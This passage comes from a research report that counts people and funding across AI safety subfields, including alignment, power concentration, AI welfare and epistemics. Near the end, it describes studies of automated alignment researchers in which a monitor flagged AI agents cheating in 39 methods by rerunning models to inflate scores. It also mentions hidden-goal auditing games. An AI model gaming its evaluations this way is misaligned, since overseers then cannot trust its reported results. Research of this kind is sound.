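| Forethought | 14 | a quarter to three fifths | 3.5 to 8.4 | 3 to 7, under power concentration |
| Stone and Hamilton's organisation | 2 to 5 | half to all | 1 to 5 | none |
| Others on the space lists | 8 to 13 | a tenth to a quarter | 0.8 to 3.3 | none |
| AI rights, beyond the welfare count | 3 to 8 | a fifth to a half | 0.6 to 4 | none |
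| Lock-in (Formation Research) | 1 to 4 | none left | 0 | all, under power concentration |
| Economists of full automation | 5 to 20 | a tenth to a half | 0.5 to 10 | none |
| Total | 33 to 64 | | 6.4 to 30.7 | |

Without the people who appear under power concentration, the headcount falls to between 25 and 57. The FTE column needs no such correction because it already excludes time counted under other areas. The FTE total is about 6 to 31, almost the same as the range for power concentration, though this is partly a coincidence. Economists alone make up a third of the high FTE total, which would drop to about 23 if there turned out to be five of them instead of 20.

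The narrow rule also excludes most people who call their work AI governance. McAleese counted 489 FTE in policy, governance and advocacy, mostly working on rules for current or near-future systems, such as testing requirements and export controls. Some of that work would carry over to a world in which AI does most jobs. If 10% of it did, it would amount to 49 FTE, more than the whole specialised field. McAleese's total of 1,100 already includes 8 FTE for Forethought, so anyone who adds the table above to that total should first subtract those 8 to avoid double-counting.

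## Counting the money

Spending figures can help check head counts, because many funders publish their grants while few organisations publish how their staff divide their time. But spending figures are easier to misread, because a grant may cover three years, pay for computers as well as people, or pass through two funders who both report it.

### Which money outsiders can see

Foundations with public grant lists are the most visible source. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which mainly gives away the money of Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, publishes each recipient and amount. Coefficient Giving, by far the largest funder of AI safety, has a public database, but it is incomplete. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest of funders that the grant platform Manifund last updated on 1 November, mentions three large grants missing from the database, including $160 million for Resolution,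 a new alignment organisation. Old entries also change. In the two weeks to 1 October, the 2025 total for one of Coefficient's funds fell from $97 million to $85 million, apparently because staff re-dated or reclassified grants.

Private donations are harder to track. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors and runs private funds, mostly publishes totals. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF), which pools money from several donors, publishes no yearly figures. Manifund estimates that AISTOF gave $15 million in 2025, but can itemise only 9% of all the money the fund has given.

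Governments announce research awards, though the announced amounts often include money from other funders. AI companies announce their gifts to outsiders but publish almost nothing about what their own safety teams cost.

### Technical safety in 2025 and 2026

Manifund's estimates for AI safety funders are below, in millions of dollars. The bottom row is the sum of the others.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
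|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | 100 |
| SFF | 35 | 64 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 |
| AISTOF | 15 | 40 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 |
| Four smaller funders | 7 | 33 |
| Total | 566 | 1,852 |

These amounts include policy work and training programmes, so they are too broad to measure spending on technical alignment. Coefficient accounts for 72% of the 2025 total, so the total depends more on how Coefficient classifies its grants than on all the other rows combined. Manifund reached $409 million by adding together two of Coefficient's funds, one for AI and one for global catastrophic risks in general.

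Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives a better figure for technical work. The foundation committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and in September 2026 it was on track to commit more than $1 billion that year. It committed $352 million in August, slightly more than in all of 2025. These figures exclude its biosecurity commitments, which total more than $150 million so far in 2026.

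The scope still makes a large difference. Longterm Wiki's *All Source Checks* (2026) cites a LessWrong analysis that found only $28 million of technical AI safety grants in the foundation's records for 2024, a sixth of the $168 million. Security and fieldbuilding probably explain much of the gap, and missing or late database entries may explain some of the rest. McAleese's 2023 overview of AI safety funding is useful only as history because commitments are growing so fast.

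Forecasts for the current year also need a date, because they can change within months. The summer version of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) based its estimate for Longview Philanthropy on a running total on Longview's website, which had risen from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June. Doubling the increase gives $354 million for the year. By November the estimate was $200 million, based on a target in Longview's old hiring materials. Longview's figures for 2025 vary too. In one post, Longview said it had directed over $50 million, while a staff member later said over $60 million and a job advertisement gave over $75 million. All three could be true, since each is a minimum and the totals also cover nuclear weapons and other subjects.

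The main government programme with a published amount is the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project. Its first round awarded £27 million to 60 projects in eight countries, and a second round is due in the summer (Cummings, 2026, *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Projects*). Only part of the £27 million is government money. OpenAI gave $7.5 million (about £5.6 million), a fifth of the total, and Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Schmidt Sciences and AISTOF also contributed. In the United States, the defence research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation run AI Forge, which offers universities about $1.5 million per project for a year of research on interpretability, control and robustness. Neither figure includes what government institutes spend on their own staff.

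AI companies' internal spending on technical safety can only be estimated from staff numbers. McAleese counted 90 FTE at the companies, which is probably too low. If each person's pay and overheads come to $1 million a year, 90 people cost $90 million and 300 would cost $300 million. Computing time for their experiments would add to this, and no company publishes how much of it goes to safety. The companies may therefore spend almost as much on technical safety as Coefficient committed in 2025, or more.

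### Power concentration

The $4 million grant round that 80,000 Hours knew of in September 2025 came from the Future of Life Institute (FLI). FLI's newsletter announced a *New $4 million grants program!*, but the call for proposals, *How to mitigate AI-driven power concentration*, offered "up to $4M", and FLI expected to award between $1 million and $4 million. Reviewers considered applications in July and October 2024, and FLI funded 13 projects, which could last up to three years. The only public round known in late 2025 was therefore already a year old.

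Only some of the 13 projects fit the narrow scope that Rose Hadshar used for her few dozen people. Formation Research, which is in the count of people, is forecasting how likely various forms of lock-in are. Another team is working out which scenarios for AI-enabled power concentration are most likely, starting from laws on mass surveillance. But the newsrooms CalMatters and The Markup are tracking AI companies' lobbying and campaign contributions, and OpenMined is building a system that pays publishers when AI companies use their data. The Center for AI Safety received money to run its own call for research on safeguards that people can't easily remove from open-weight models, which anyone can download. Such safeguards are mostly a defence against misuse.

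If FLI awarded the full $4 million, the average grant was about $308,000. If three to six of the projects fit Hadshar's narrow definition of AI-enabled power concentration, the round put $0.9 million to $1.8 million into that problem, spread over up to three years.

More money has since become available. In September 2026 the German investor Jan Beckers committed €50 million over three to seven years to the GTR AI Safety Fund, which covers six subjects, including power concentration. That is €7 million to €17 million a year. If the fund split this equally among the subjects, power concentration would get €1.2 million to €2.8 million a year, but the fund has not published how it will divide the money.

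Private money is probably larger than any of this. One aim of Macroscopic, a Swiss non-profit, is to prevent catastrophic misuse of AI "by malevolent or fanatical actors", according to EA Forum's *Macroscopic Ventures* (2026). It gave about $30 million in 2025 across all its aims. If 5% of that went to power concentration, it would be $1.5 million, more than FLI's round provides per year. SFF also recommended $706,000 in 2025 for Alignment of Complex Systems, the Prague group that studies gradual disempowerment, though the group also studies other topics and $306,000 of the sum depended on matching donations.

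### AI welfare

In early 2024, 80,000 Hours was not aware of much funding dedicated to digital minds. The first large call for applications came on 28 May 2025, when *Digital sentience funding opportunities* (zdgroff, 2025) announced the Digital Sentience Consortium, made up of Longview, Macroscopic and The Navigation Fund. The consortium offered research fellowships, career transition fellowships and grants for applied projects, with a deadline of 9 July 2025.

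None of the three published a total. A notice from Longview, preserved in Granted AI's *Digital Sentience Fund*, gives some idea of the scale. It says the consortium left about $2.5 million of projects that Longview had vetted but could not fund. At $200,000 per person-year, that would pay for 12.5 person-years, close to the low estimate of 13.5 FTE for everyone working on AI welfare.

Longview Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2026), for a second call that closed on 24 July 2026, offered typical grants of $50,000 to $2 million for applied work, and fellowships that pay $55,000 to $150,000 a year for one or two years. It gives no total either. According to *New round of digital minds funding opportunities at Longview* (zdgroff, 2026), Longview's funding priorities have moved towards how society should respond to AI systems that may have moral status. Some of the money may therefore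 pay for work on law and institutions that would fall under post-AGI governance in a count of people.

Two changes among the funders make the amounts even harder to follow. The Navigation Fund has handed its part of the work to the Astera Institute, according to Longview Philanthropy's *Career Transition Fellowships on Digital Sentience*. Astera also has the ten-year neuroscience programme of more than $600 million, so somebody searching for its spending on consciousness could easily find that figure instead. The Digital Minds Newsletter reported that Good Ventures, the foundation behind most of Coefficient's money, appeared open to supporting work on digital minds. A single Coefficient grant of the size it now gives to alignment groups could exceed a year's spending on the whole field.

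### AI epistemics and post-AGI governance

No funder seems to have announced a total for AI epistemics, so the amounts have to come from individual grants. The clearest examples in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) are $750,000 for the forecasting platform Metaculus, $195,000 for the AI & Democracy Foundation and $100,000 for the Plurality Institute, which studies tools for cooperation. These add up to just over $1 million. In November 2026 the prediction market Manifold said it would receive $275,000 through Lightcone Commons, a new grant-making platform that pools several donors' money. FLI's power concentration round also funded an epistemics project, in which the Montreal institute Mila simulates social networks to test defences against AI-powered manipulation.

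EA Funds launched the Transformative AI Fund in August 2026 to replace its Long-Term Future Fund. The new fund explicitly covers post-AGI governance, along with other governance work, technical safety, fieldbuilding and forecasting. It began with a seed grant of about $1 million, and Manifund expects it to give $4 million in 2026, but none of its grants were public by 1 November.

Little of the money is visible in small public grants, and Forethought is an example. SFF recommended $103,000 for it in 2025, and Manifund's *Where regrantors give* lists $200,000 dated February 2026. The two sums together would pay for about one and a half person-years at $200,000 each. Forethought has 14 staff, who would cost $2.8 million a year at the same rate, so the rest must come from larger grants or private donors.

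FLI has also funded some work on life after AGI. Since 2024 it has supported the Windfall Trust, which aims to build a global safety net for people who lose their jobs to AI. Its *FLI Announces 16 Grants for Problem-Solving AI* lists grants to design an international organisation to regulate AGI and a treaty against misaligned AGI, although the treaty would count as misalignment work.

Much larger sums go to work on AI's effects on society. MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* describes a five-year programme by ten foundations for work on democracy, labour, education, the arts and security. Spread evenly, it would provide $100 million a year. By May 2026 its pooled fund had awarded $8 million and set aside $10 million for an open call, according to Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants*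 (2026). Ford Foundation's announcement of the same title lists the Center for Democracy and Technology, which works on civil liberties online, among the recipients of $500,000 each. Google's *Supporting new research on the impacts of AI* describes a further $15 million that Google.org has given to think tanks and universities. Like a broad head count, these sums cover many kinds of work, so they are not comparable with the $351 million for technical safety.

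### How totals mislead

Grants that cover several years are the most common source of error. Coefficient recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that may be misaligned, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which measures AI progress. Kairos, which recruits people into AI safety, has raised $50 million from Coefficient for two years. The three grants total about $188 million, or about $83 million a year if spent evenly, so counting the full commitments as one year's spending would overstate that spending by more than a factor of two. In small fields, a year's commitments can also understate activity. Once FLI's money has been spent, the next year's public total for power concentration could drop to almost nothing while the same people carry on with other funding.

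Amounts that funders announce can also differ from what they pay. SFF recommended $34.33 million in 2025, but $9.71 million of that was matching pledges, which recipients get only if other people donate too. At the time of the announcement, only $6.15 million had gone out. SFF has since lowered the total it recommended in its main 2026 round by $1.45 million, to $63.13 million, and it warns that details may still change. In June 2026 the OpenAI Foundation said it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", which includes biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people as well as model safety. By 1 November it had still not published a list of these grants. Manifund estimates that $250 million will come from the foundation for 2026, but outsiders cannot check who will receive it, and only some of it will go to alignment.

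Regranting is when one funder gives money to another, which passes it on. In 2025 Coefficient gave BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, $25.6 million over three years, and BlueDot has since given out $9.15 million in small grants, so adding the two funders' totals may count some dollars twice. AISTOF made $1.75 million of its 2025 grants through Manifund, and Lightcone Commons receives money from Tallinn, Moskovitz and the Long-Term Future Fund, all of whom also give in other ways. Adding recipients' totals to funders' totals causes a similar error. The research non-profit FAR.AI announced more than $30 million in commitments for 2025 in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). Its backers include Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and SFF, whose own totals already include their grants to it.

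Manifund says this overlap should not change the overall picture. That seems right for AI safety as a whole, because the $1.75 million that AISTOF gave through Manifund is 0.3% of the 2025 total. But double-counting the same amount in power concentration would more than double a yearly figure of $1.3 million from FLI's round. A count for a small area should therefore include each grant only once, under its final recipient.

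In October 2026 the chipmaker NVIDIA committed computing power "valued at $250 million" over five years to British research on the safety and security of AI agents. That is $50 million a year, enough to pay 250 people $200,000 each, but the gift is compute and doesn't cover salaries. Its value also depends on what NVIDIA would otherwise charge. Coefficient is encouraging its alignment grantees to budget for more compute and higher salaries, so some of the increase in its giving will also buy more resources per person. Philosophers and lawyers working on AI welfare or space governance need much less compute and much lower salaries, so the same money buys more of their time.

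Labels can hide what a grant is for. SFF created its Freedom Track in 2024, according to Survival and Flourishing Fund's *S-Process Tracks* (2026). The track's evaluators recommended $13.99 million in 2025, but counting all of it as funding for work against concentrated power could be misleading. It includes $1.56 million for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest alignment organisations, and $1 million for PIBBSS, which McAleese counts under technical safety. Conversely, the grant for gradual disempowerment research could be mistaken for alignment funding, because SFF lists it as general support for a group with "Alignment" in its name.

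A search for "concentrated power" would find Ford Foundation's *General support for research* (2025), a $367,500 grant to the AI Now Institute for a year's work on concentrated power in the tech industry, which is broad in scope. It would miss Coefficient's AI governance call, *Request for Proposals*, which closed in January 2026 and covered policy, law and strategic analysis in general. Proposals on post-AGI governance could have qualified, but their grants would probably appear under AI governance. The only reliable way to count the money is to read the purpose of each grant and, for "general support", to find out how the organisation spends its time.

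### From dollars to person-years

Converting money into people requires an estimate of what it costs to employ one person for a year. Longview's digital minds fellowships give a basis for one. A fellow at a university can earn up to $120,000, plus standard benefits and a research budget of 10% of salary. If benefits add 30% of salary and the university adds 15% to the total for overheads, the highest salary costs 120 + 12 + 36 = $168,000, or about $193,000 with overheads. The lowest salary of $55,000 costs about $89,000 on the same assumptions. A round $200,000 is reasonable for an experienced researcher, too high for a junior one and far too low for an employee of an AI company.

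At that rate, $4 million pays for 20 person-years, or 6.7 FTE over three years. The count for power concentration is 6.5 to 29.5 FTE, so the round pays for perhaps a quarter to all of that amount of work each year, though much of the money went to journalists and others outside the count. At $100,000 a person the round would pay for 13 FTE, and at $300,000 for 4.4. If only $0.9 million to $1.8 million fits the narrow scope, it pays for 1.5 to 3 FTE, so the people in the narrow count must be funded mostly from other sources. This agrees with what 80,000 Hours says about private funding, and with the fact that Forethought's staff and several university researchers were already employed before the round.

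The conversion also works in the other direction and gives an implied cost for each area:

| Area | FTE | Cost at $200,000 per FTE |
|---|---|---|
| Power concentration | 6.5 to 29.5 | $1.3 million to $5.9 million |
| AI welfare | 13.5 to 53 | $2.7 million to $10.6 million |
| AI epistemics | 16 to 83 | $3.2 million to $16.6 million |
| Post-AGI governance | 6.4 to 30.7 | $1.3 million to $6.1 million |
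| Total | 42.4 to 196.2 | $8.5 million to $39.2 million |

These are estimates of what the work costs. Funders may pay less, because universities pay many of the philosophers and economists and some people work unpaid. The table can still help identify implausible headcounts. If the high estimate for AI epistemics were right, somebody would have to be paying about $17 million a year, while the grants above total little more than $1 million. Private donors or investors may well be paying the difference, but until somebody identifies them, the gap is a reason to prefer the lower half of the range.

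Dividing the money for technical safety by a standard salary would greatly exaggerate the number of people working on it. Coefficient's $351 million for 2025 would pay for 1,755 person-years at $200,000, but McAleese's list has only 463 technical FTE outside companies and government bodies, which makes $758,000 per person. The $160 million for Resolution alone would pay for 800 person-years, more than his whole list. Multi-year grants, compute, security, fieldbuilding and people missing from his list all help explain the difference, but the public figures are not detailed enough to separate these causes.

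### The dollar ratio

Between 42% and 85% of McAleese's list strictly concerns misalignment. Applying that share to Coefficient's $351 million gives roughly $150 million to $300 million for alignment in 2025. This assumes that Coefficient divides its money in the same proportions as the field divides its people, which may not be true.

Alignment received about 4 to 35 times as much as the implied $8.5 million to $39.2 million for the four other areas together, and about 25 to 230 times as much as the amount implied for power concentration alone. If the companies themselves spent $60 million to $300 million on alignment, including that money raises the ratio for the four areas to between 5 and 70. These ranges are wide because they combine uncertain estimates of both money and people.

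The money estimates for the smaller areas are calculated from head counts, so the ratio of dollars is not independent evidence for the ratio of people. Using only published programmes avoids this. FLI's round provides at most $1.3 million a year, and $150 million to $300 million is about 110 to 220 times that. But this compares most of the money on one side with a single programme on the other, so it overstates the gap by however much private donors give to the smaller areas.

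The ratio has almost certainly risen in 2026. If Coefficient commits $1 billion with the same strict share, alignment will receive about $420 million to $850 million, and if spending on the four areas stayed level, the ratio would be between about 11 and 100. Counting two-year grants at half their value would halve it. The other areas have also grown, with Longview's second call, the GTR fund and the Transformative AI Fund, but their spending would have to nearly triple to keep the ratio at its 2025 level, and funders have announced nothing close to that.

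## Checking a count and putting a range on the ratio

Two people can correctly divide the published figures for alignment by those for power concentration and get ratios of 10 to 1 and 300 to 1, mostly because they chose different figures. Six checks catch the most common mismatches, each of which tends to push the ratio in a particular direction by a roughly predictable amount.

### The same scope on both sides

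Every count excludes some people whose ordinary work helps with the problem. Counts of people working on AI epistemics usually leave out scholars who study misinformation. An alignment count compared with one of these then has to leave out academics who make models more robust for reasons unrelated to advanced AI, since both groups help only in passing. A reader can test a pair of counts by taking each group excluded from one and checking that the matching group is excluded from the other. For power concentration, antitrust lawyers match the engineers who do post-training at AI companies. If the power concentration count excludes the lawyers but the alignment count includes the engineers, the ratio of alignment to power concentration is too high.

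Mistakes of this kind distort a small count far more than a large one. Including everyone in McAleese's university groups would raise the strict alignment count by 31 to 94 FTE, or at most 37%. Including the 2,000 fact-checkers from the earlier illustration would multiply the AI epistemics count by at least 25.

The next table shows how mismatched scopes distort the ratio. The narrow counts come from earlier sections. The broad alignment count adds the 500 post-training staff to McAleese's 604. The broad power concentration count adds 10 to 100 FTE, which is what 10,000 lawyers, officials and campaigners would contribute if 0.1% to 1% of their work helped. The 10,000 and the percentages are invented, so the table illustrates the error but doesn't estimate the size of the broad field.

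| Alignment to power concentration | Power concentration, narrow (6.5 to 29.5 FTE) | Power concentration, broad (16.5 to 129.5 FTE) |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment, narrow (256 to 513 FTE) | 9 to 79 | 2 to 31 |
| Alignment, broad (about 1,100 FTE) | 37 to 170 | 9 to 67 |

With these inputs, the ratio is almost the same whether both counts are narrow or both are broad. Using a narrow count for one area and a broad count for the other changes it by a factor of between two and about four. The usual mistake is to divide a broad count of alignment by a narrow count of the other area, which makes the gap look too big. This probably happens because the people who publish such comparisons want to show that the smaller area is neglected.

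### The same unit and the same year

Most figures for alignment are in FTE and most for the smaller areas are headcounts, so dividing one by the other without converting makes the gap look too small. For power concentration, the headcount of 23 to 56 is about two to three and a half times the FTE. For longtermist space governance, the headcount of 10 to 15 is three to five times the FTE of about 3. If the only figure for an area is a headcount, it is better to convert it with a stated guess about how much time people spend on the area than to use it unconverted.

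The relevant year for a count is the year somebody made it, which can be long before the date on the page. The "few dozen" for AI welfare dates from early 2024, and the article still included it two years later. If technical safety grew by McAleese's 21% a year, his September 2025 count of 604 FTE implies about 445 in early 2024 and about 770 in December 2026. Dividing 770 by a number from early 2024 overstates the gap by about 70%, unless AI welfare has stood still. Comparing the old figure of 400 with a recent count for power concentration understates the gap. Only about 300 of the 400 were technical, half of what McAleese found in 2025.

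The growth rates of the small areas are unknown, and their size changes in jumps. Forethought's six-month fellowship alone put more FTE into longtermist space governance than the whole field had before, and then the fellowship ended. When a small count is a year or more old, it is better to give the ratio twice, once assuming no growth in the small area and once assuming it grew as fast as alignment.

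### Work that serves two problems

80,000 Hours points out that alignment audits help against both AI takeover and power concentration, so anyone counting the people who work on each problem has to decide where to count the auditors.

Suppose alignment has 400 FTE, including 20 auditors of this kind, and power concentration has 15 FTE, not counting them. There are three reasonable ways to treat the 20 auditors.

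| Where the auditors count | Alignment | Power concentration | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under alignment only | 400 | 15 | 27 to 1 |
| Half under each | 390 | 25 | 16 to 1 |
| In full under both | 400 | 35 | 11 to 1 |

Moving the auditors from alignment to power concentration hardly changes the alignment count but more than doubles the power concentration count. A total for the whole field should count each auditor once, or as half a person under each problem, because counting them in full under both would make the total too high by 20 people. An estimate of how much effort bears on each problem should count them in full under both. The counts in earlier sections put auditors under alignment only, so they make power concentration look more neglected than it is, perhaps by a factor of up to two.

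Nobody has counted these auditors, and 20 is only a plausible number. 80,000 Hours names six organisations that have worked on power concentration or are interested in it. Two of them, Apollo Research and Redwood Research, have 29 FTE between them on McAleese's technical list, and two others, Forethought and the Future of Life Institute, are on his non-technical list. Dividing his total of 1,100 by "a few dozen" therefore counts some of the same people in both numbers.

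Shared work can both reduce and increase the same risk. 80,000 Hours points out that tighter information security at AI companies could concentrate power somewhat by slowing the spread of AI capabilities, but also makes it harder for an insider to plant a secret loyalty. It expects the second effect to be larger. More government oversight of AI companies could make a takeover by a company harder and one by officials easier. Counting a security engineer as half a person working on power concentration assumes that the engineer's work helps on balance.

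### Following the citation

The 80,000 Hours career guide estimates that "probably around 1,000" people do research into AI control and alignment. Control here means safeguards that prevent a disaster even if a system is misaligned. The guide's note on this number cites McAleese and describes his figures as about 600 technical and 500 non-technical full-time researchers, a total of 1,100 people "working on AI alignment and safety".

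McAleese counted FTE at AI safety organisations. His 500 non-technical FTE include 50 officials at the European AI Office and 20 FTE at the campaign group Pause AI. The guide's note describes the whole count as researchers on alignment and safety, and its main text describes it as researchers on alignment and control. The description gets narrower at each step, but the number only falls from 1,100 to 1,000. A figure of 600 fits the main text best, so the guide overstates the number by two thirds. The strict reading leaves 250 to 500 people, which makes the guide's figure two to four times too high.

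The guide's "only tens of people" for power concentration, whose note leads to a table of historical incomes, adds no evidence to Hadshar's estimate.

The counts for AI welfare also differ. The guide says that "only a handful of people" work on how to treat digital minds, whereas the organisation's own article on the subject says a few dozen. If a handful is 5 and a few dozen is 36, the ratio of 600 to these counts is 120 to 1 or 17 to 1. The two counts may be consistent, because the guide is discussing a narrower question, how to avoid both treating AI systems as tools and giving them rights that would let them dominate.

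Figures change further as other sites copy them. *Safety Research & Resources*, a page on an AI risk wiki, credits McAleese's analysis for a table in which governance staff grow by 30% a year. McAleese gives no such rate. He fitted a straight line to the number of non-technical staff and an exponential curve only to the number of technical staff. The same page credits 80,000 Hours with an estimate of "several thousand people" on major AI risks, which is evidence of 80,000 Hours' view and not a separate estimate.

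Tracing each figure back to whoever made the original estimate shows whether several figures agree independently. Todd's blog, the career guide and Hadshar's profile, for example, probably amount to one estimate for power concentration. Treating it as three doesn't raise or lower the ratio, but it makes the range look much narrower than it is.

### People whom the insider doesn't know

Insider counts tend to be too low, which makes the gap between work on these problems and work on alignment look too big. A count alone doesn't show how many people are missing, but a technique called capture-recapture can help estimate that number if two people make lists separately.

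Ecologists use capture-recapture to count fish. They might catch 100 fish in a lake, mark them and put them back, then catch another 100 some days later. If 20 of these have marks, marked fish make up about a fifth of the fish in the lake, so the lake holds about 500. For a count of people, being on the first list takes the place of the mark.

Suppose a researcher in Oxford lists everybody she knows who works on power concentration and gets 20 names. A lawyer at a think tank in Washington, who hasn't seen her list, gets 15 names. Ten names are on both lists, so the two of them have found 25 different people. The researcher found 10 of the lawyer's 15, or two thirds. If she is equally good at finding people the lawyer doesn't know, her 20 names are two thirds of the field, and the field has 30 people. The formula is

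N = (n₁ × n₂) ÷ m = (20 × 15) ÷ 10 = 30

where n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the lists and m is the number of names they share. Five people are on neither list. If the lists had shared only 6 names, the estimate would be 50, with 21 people missing from both. With 12 shared names it would be 25, with two missing. For lists this short the plain formula tends to come out a little high, so statisticians often add one to each of the three numbers and subtract one from the result. In the example this gives (21 × 16) ÷ 11 − 1, or about 29.5.

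The method assumes that the lists are independent, use the same definition and date from the same time, and that everyone is about equally easy to find. The last assumption fails in small fields, where everyone knows the people who write the papers and speak at the conferences. These people turn up on both lists, so the overlap is too large and the estimate is too low, and it is best read as a minimum. If the two list-makers know different people, for example because one is an engineer and the other a lawyer, the overlap is too small and the estimate too high.

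Two real lists of organisations for power concentration show how fragile the estimate can be. Hadshar's footnote names six, a later LessWrong post by a member of EuroSafeAI names three, and only Forethought is on both. The plain formula gives 6 × 3 ÷ 1 = 18 organisations and the corrected one gives 13, while the two lists name eight between them. One more shared name would have cut the plain estimate to nine. The lists also fail the assumptions, since the EuroSafeAI member had read Hadshar's profile, and Hadshar listed interested organisations while the post listed those doing most of the work. We can conclude that some organisations are on neither list, such as the Prague group that studies gradual disempowerment, but not how many.

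The same check works for the alignment count. McAleese's tables include four of Hadshar's six organisations and lack the Institute for Law & AI and the Future of Life Foundation. If the six were a random sample of AI safety organisations, he would have found about two thirds of the total, and the true number would be one and a half times his count. That would fit the view of the LessWrong reader who thought his count was 50% to 100% too low. But with only six organisations, a 95% interval for his success rate runs from 22% to 96%, so the true number could be anything from barely above his count to four and a half times as large. The six are also not a random sample, because a legal institute and a foundation that starts new projects are the sort of organisation that a search for AI safety groups would miss.

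This would be easiest to try properly in longtermist space governance. Jordan Stone has seen several lists of the people in that field, and he could report how long each list is and how many people appear on more than one, without publishing any names. But if the lists were compiled through the same introductions, the overlap would be too large.

### Work that AI agents do

A head count measures effort only if people do most of the work. In alignment, AI agents now do some of it. Earlier in 2026, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues built agents to work on the open problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. The agents outperformed human researchers. The paper described human researchers as the bottleneck in alignment because there were far more promising directions than people to pursue them.

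*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) tested the idea on ten known faults in small open models, including deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks. For each fault, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours and shared their results. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip, and sent the result to a separate evaluator. After seeing the score, it tried again. The methods had to improve several benchmarks (standard tests with a score) without making the model noticeably worse at general tasks. Chen and colleagues kept one benchmark for each fault hidden to check whether the improvement was real. The best methods improved the hidden benchmark for all ten faults.

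For comparison, 28 people with at least a year in technical safety had up to eight hours to propose methods for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. According to Anthropic, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score on deception, and the human researchers closed 20%. Starting the agents from a human idea made no difference to their results.

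Chen and colleagues point out two ways the comparison favours the agents. The human researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a result, and the agents' score is the best of roughly 150 attempts, so some of it is luck. But the agents were much cheaper, at about $4 an hour in fees for running the model, compared with $150 an hour for the researchers. Five agents working 48 hours on each of ten faults come to at most 2,400 hours and $9,600, not including the chips. If all 28 researchers used their full eight hours, they worked 224 hours for $33,600.

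At 1,800 hours to a working year, the agents' 2,400 hours equal 1.3 FTE for a year, but adding 1.3 to the alignment count would be a mistake because an agent's hour isn't equivalent to a researcher's. The agents produced 1,601 methods across all runs, most of which nobody will use, and a monitor detected cheating in 39 of them. Usually the agent had rerun the same model to get a higher score by chance. People also had to choose the faults, check the benchmarks and set the rules before any of this work was useful.

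frmsaul (2026), in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, a LessWrong post, describes this division of labour. Agents can take over tasks with a numerical result that is easy to check, while people still have to decide which numbers are worth improving and why. On this view, the number of human staff tells less and less about how many experiments a field runs. It still says something about how many people choose the problems, invent the tests and interpret surprising results.

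There is some evidence that people are still better at that part. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had experienced safety researchers compare research proposals, and kept 92 pairs on which the judges were confident and the scores clearly differed. They estimate that a human researcher would agree with the chosen answer 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, against 50% for guessing. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way, so the model may have done little better than guessing. It agreed 69% of the time on pairs whose proposals answered different questions. The researchers also found the task hard, agreeing on only 53% of comparisons before they discussed them. Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap, so a 2026 staff count may mean something different in 2028.

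The effect on the ratio depends on whether agents add more to alignment than to the other areas, and at present they probably do. The August study worked because benchmarks for deception and jailbreaks already existed, and no comparable benchmark exists for a treaty on space resources or a law against automated coups. But some of the work on power concentration does suit agents. frmsaul's list of suitable tasks includes auditing games, in which one team trains a hidden goal into a model and another team tries to find it, which is close to testing for secret loyalties. Agents can also write most of the code for epistemic tools.

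Suppose that agents raise the output of alignment researchers by 50% and that of people working on power concentration by 10%. A ratio of 600 to 30, or 20 to 1, would become 900 to 33, or 27 to 1. Both percentages are invented, but if they are about right, head counts currently understate the gap in work done by less than a factor of two. Agents may change the meaning of some head counts much more than others. Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5, a less capable model, choose the training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65% on an alignment audit, against 72% for the version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training. The number of people in post-training may soon be a poor measure of how much post-training gets done.

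Companies could help by publishing how many agent-hours, or how much computing power, they spend on alignment. Until then, a careful count can list AI labour on a separate line, outside the FTE column, with a note on what it was used for.

### Alignment against power concentration

The commonly quoted phrases give the ratios below. Every input except the 600 is an interpretation of a vague phrase, and another reader could just as reasonably choose a different number.

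| Alignment | Power concentration | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 600, from McAleese's technical list | 60, a high reading of "a few dozen" | 10 to 1 |
| 600, from McAleese's technical list | 30, a low reading of "a few dozen" | 20 to 1 |
| 3,000, a reading of "a few thousand" | 10, a reading of "even fewer" full time | 300 to 1 |

The few thousand in the last row are everybody working on the most important challenges from AI, including governance staff and the few dozen people on power concentration, while the 10 are only those working full-time on one problem. Using McAleese's 600 with the same 10 gives 60 to 1, so this difference in scope alone accounts for a factor of five in the last row.

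The other two rows have smaller faults. They divide FTE by a headcount, which makes the ratio too low by a factor of two or more, and they include the work on misuse and ordinary security that McAleese counts, which makes it too high by a factor of 1 to 2.5. These faults partly cancel, so "10 or 20 to 1" is roughly right, although each number in the division is wrong for the purpose.

A better ratio uses FTE counts with matching narrow scopes. Projecting the strict alignment range for September 2025 to December 2026 at 21% growth a year gives 325 to 650 FTE, and the range for power concentration is 6.5 to 29.5 FTE. There are three ways to get a range for the ratio from these two ranges.

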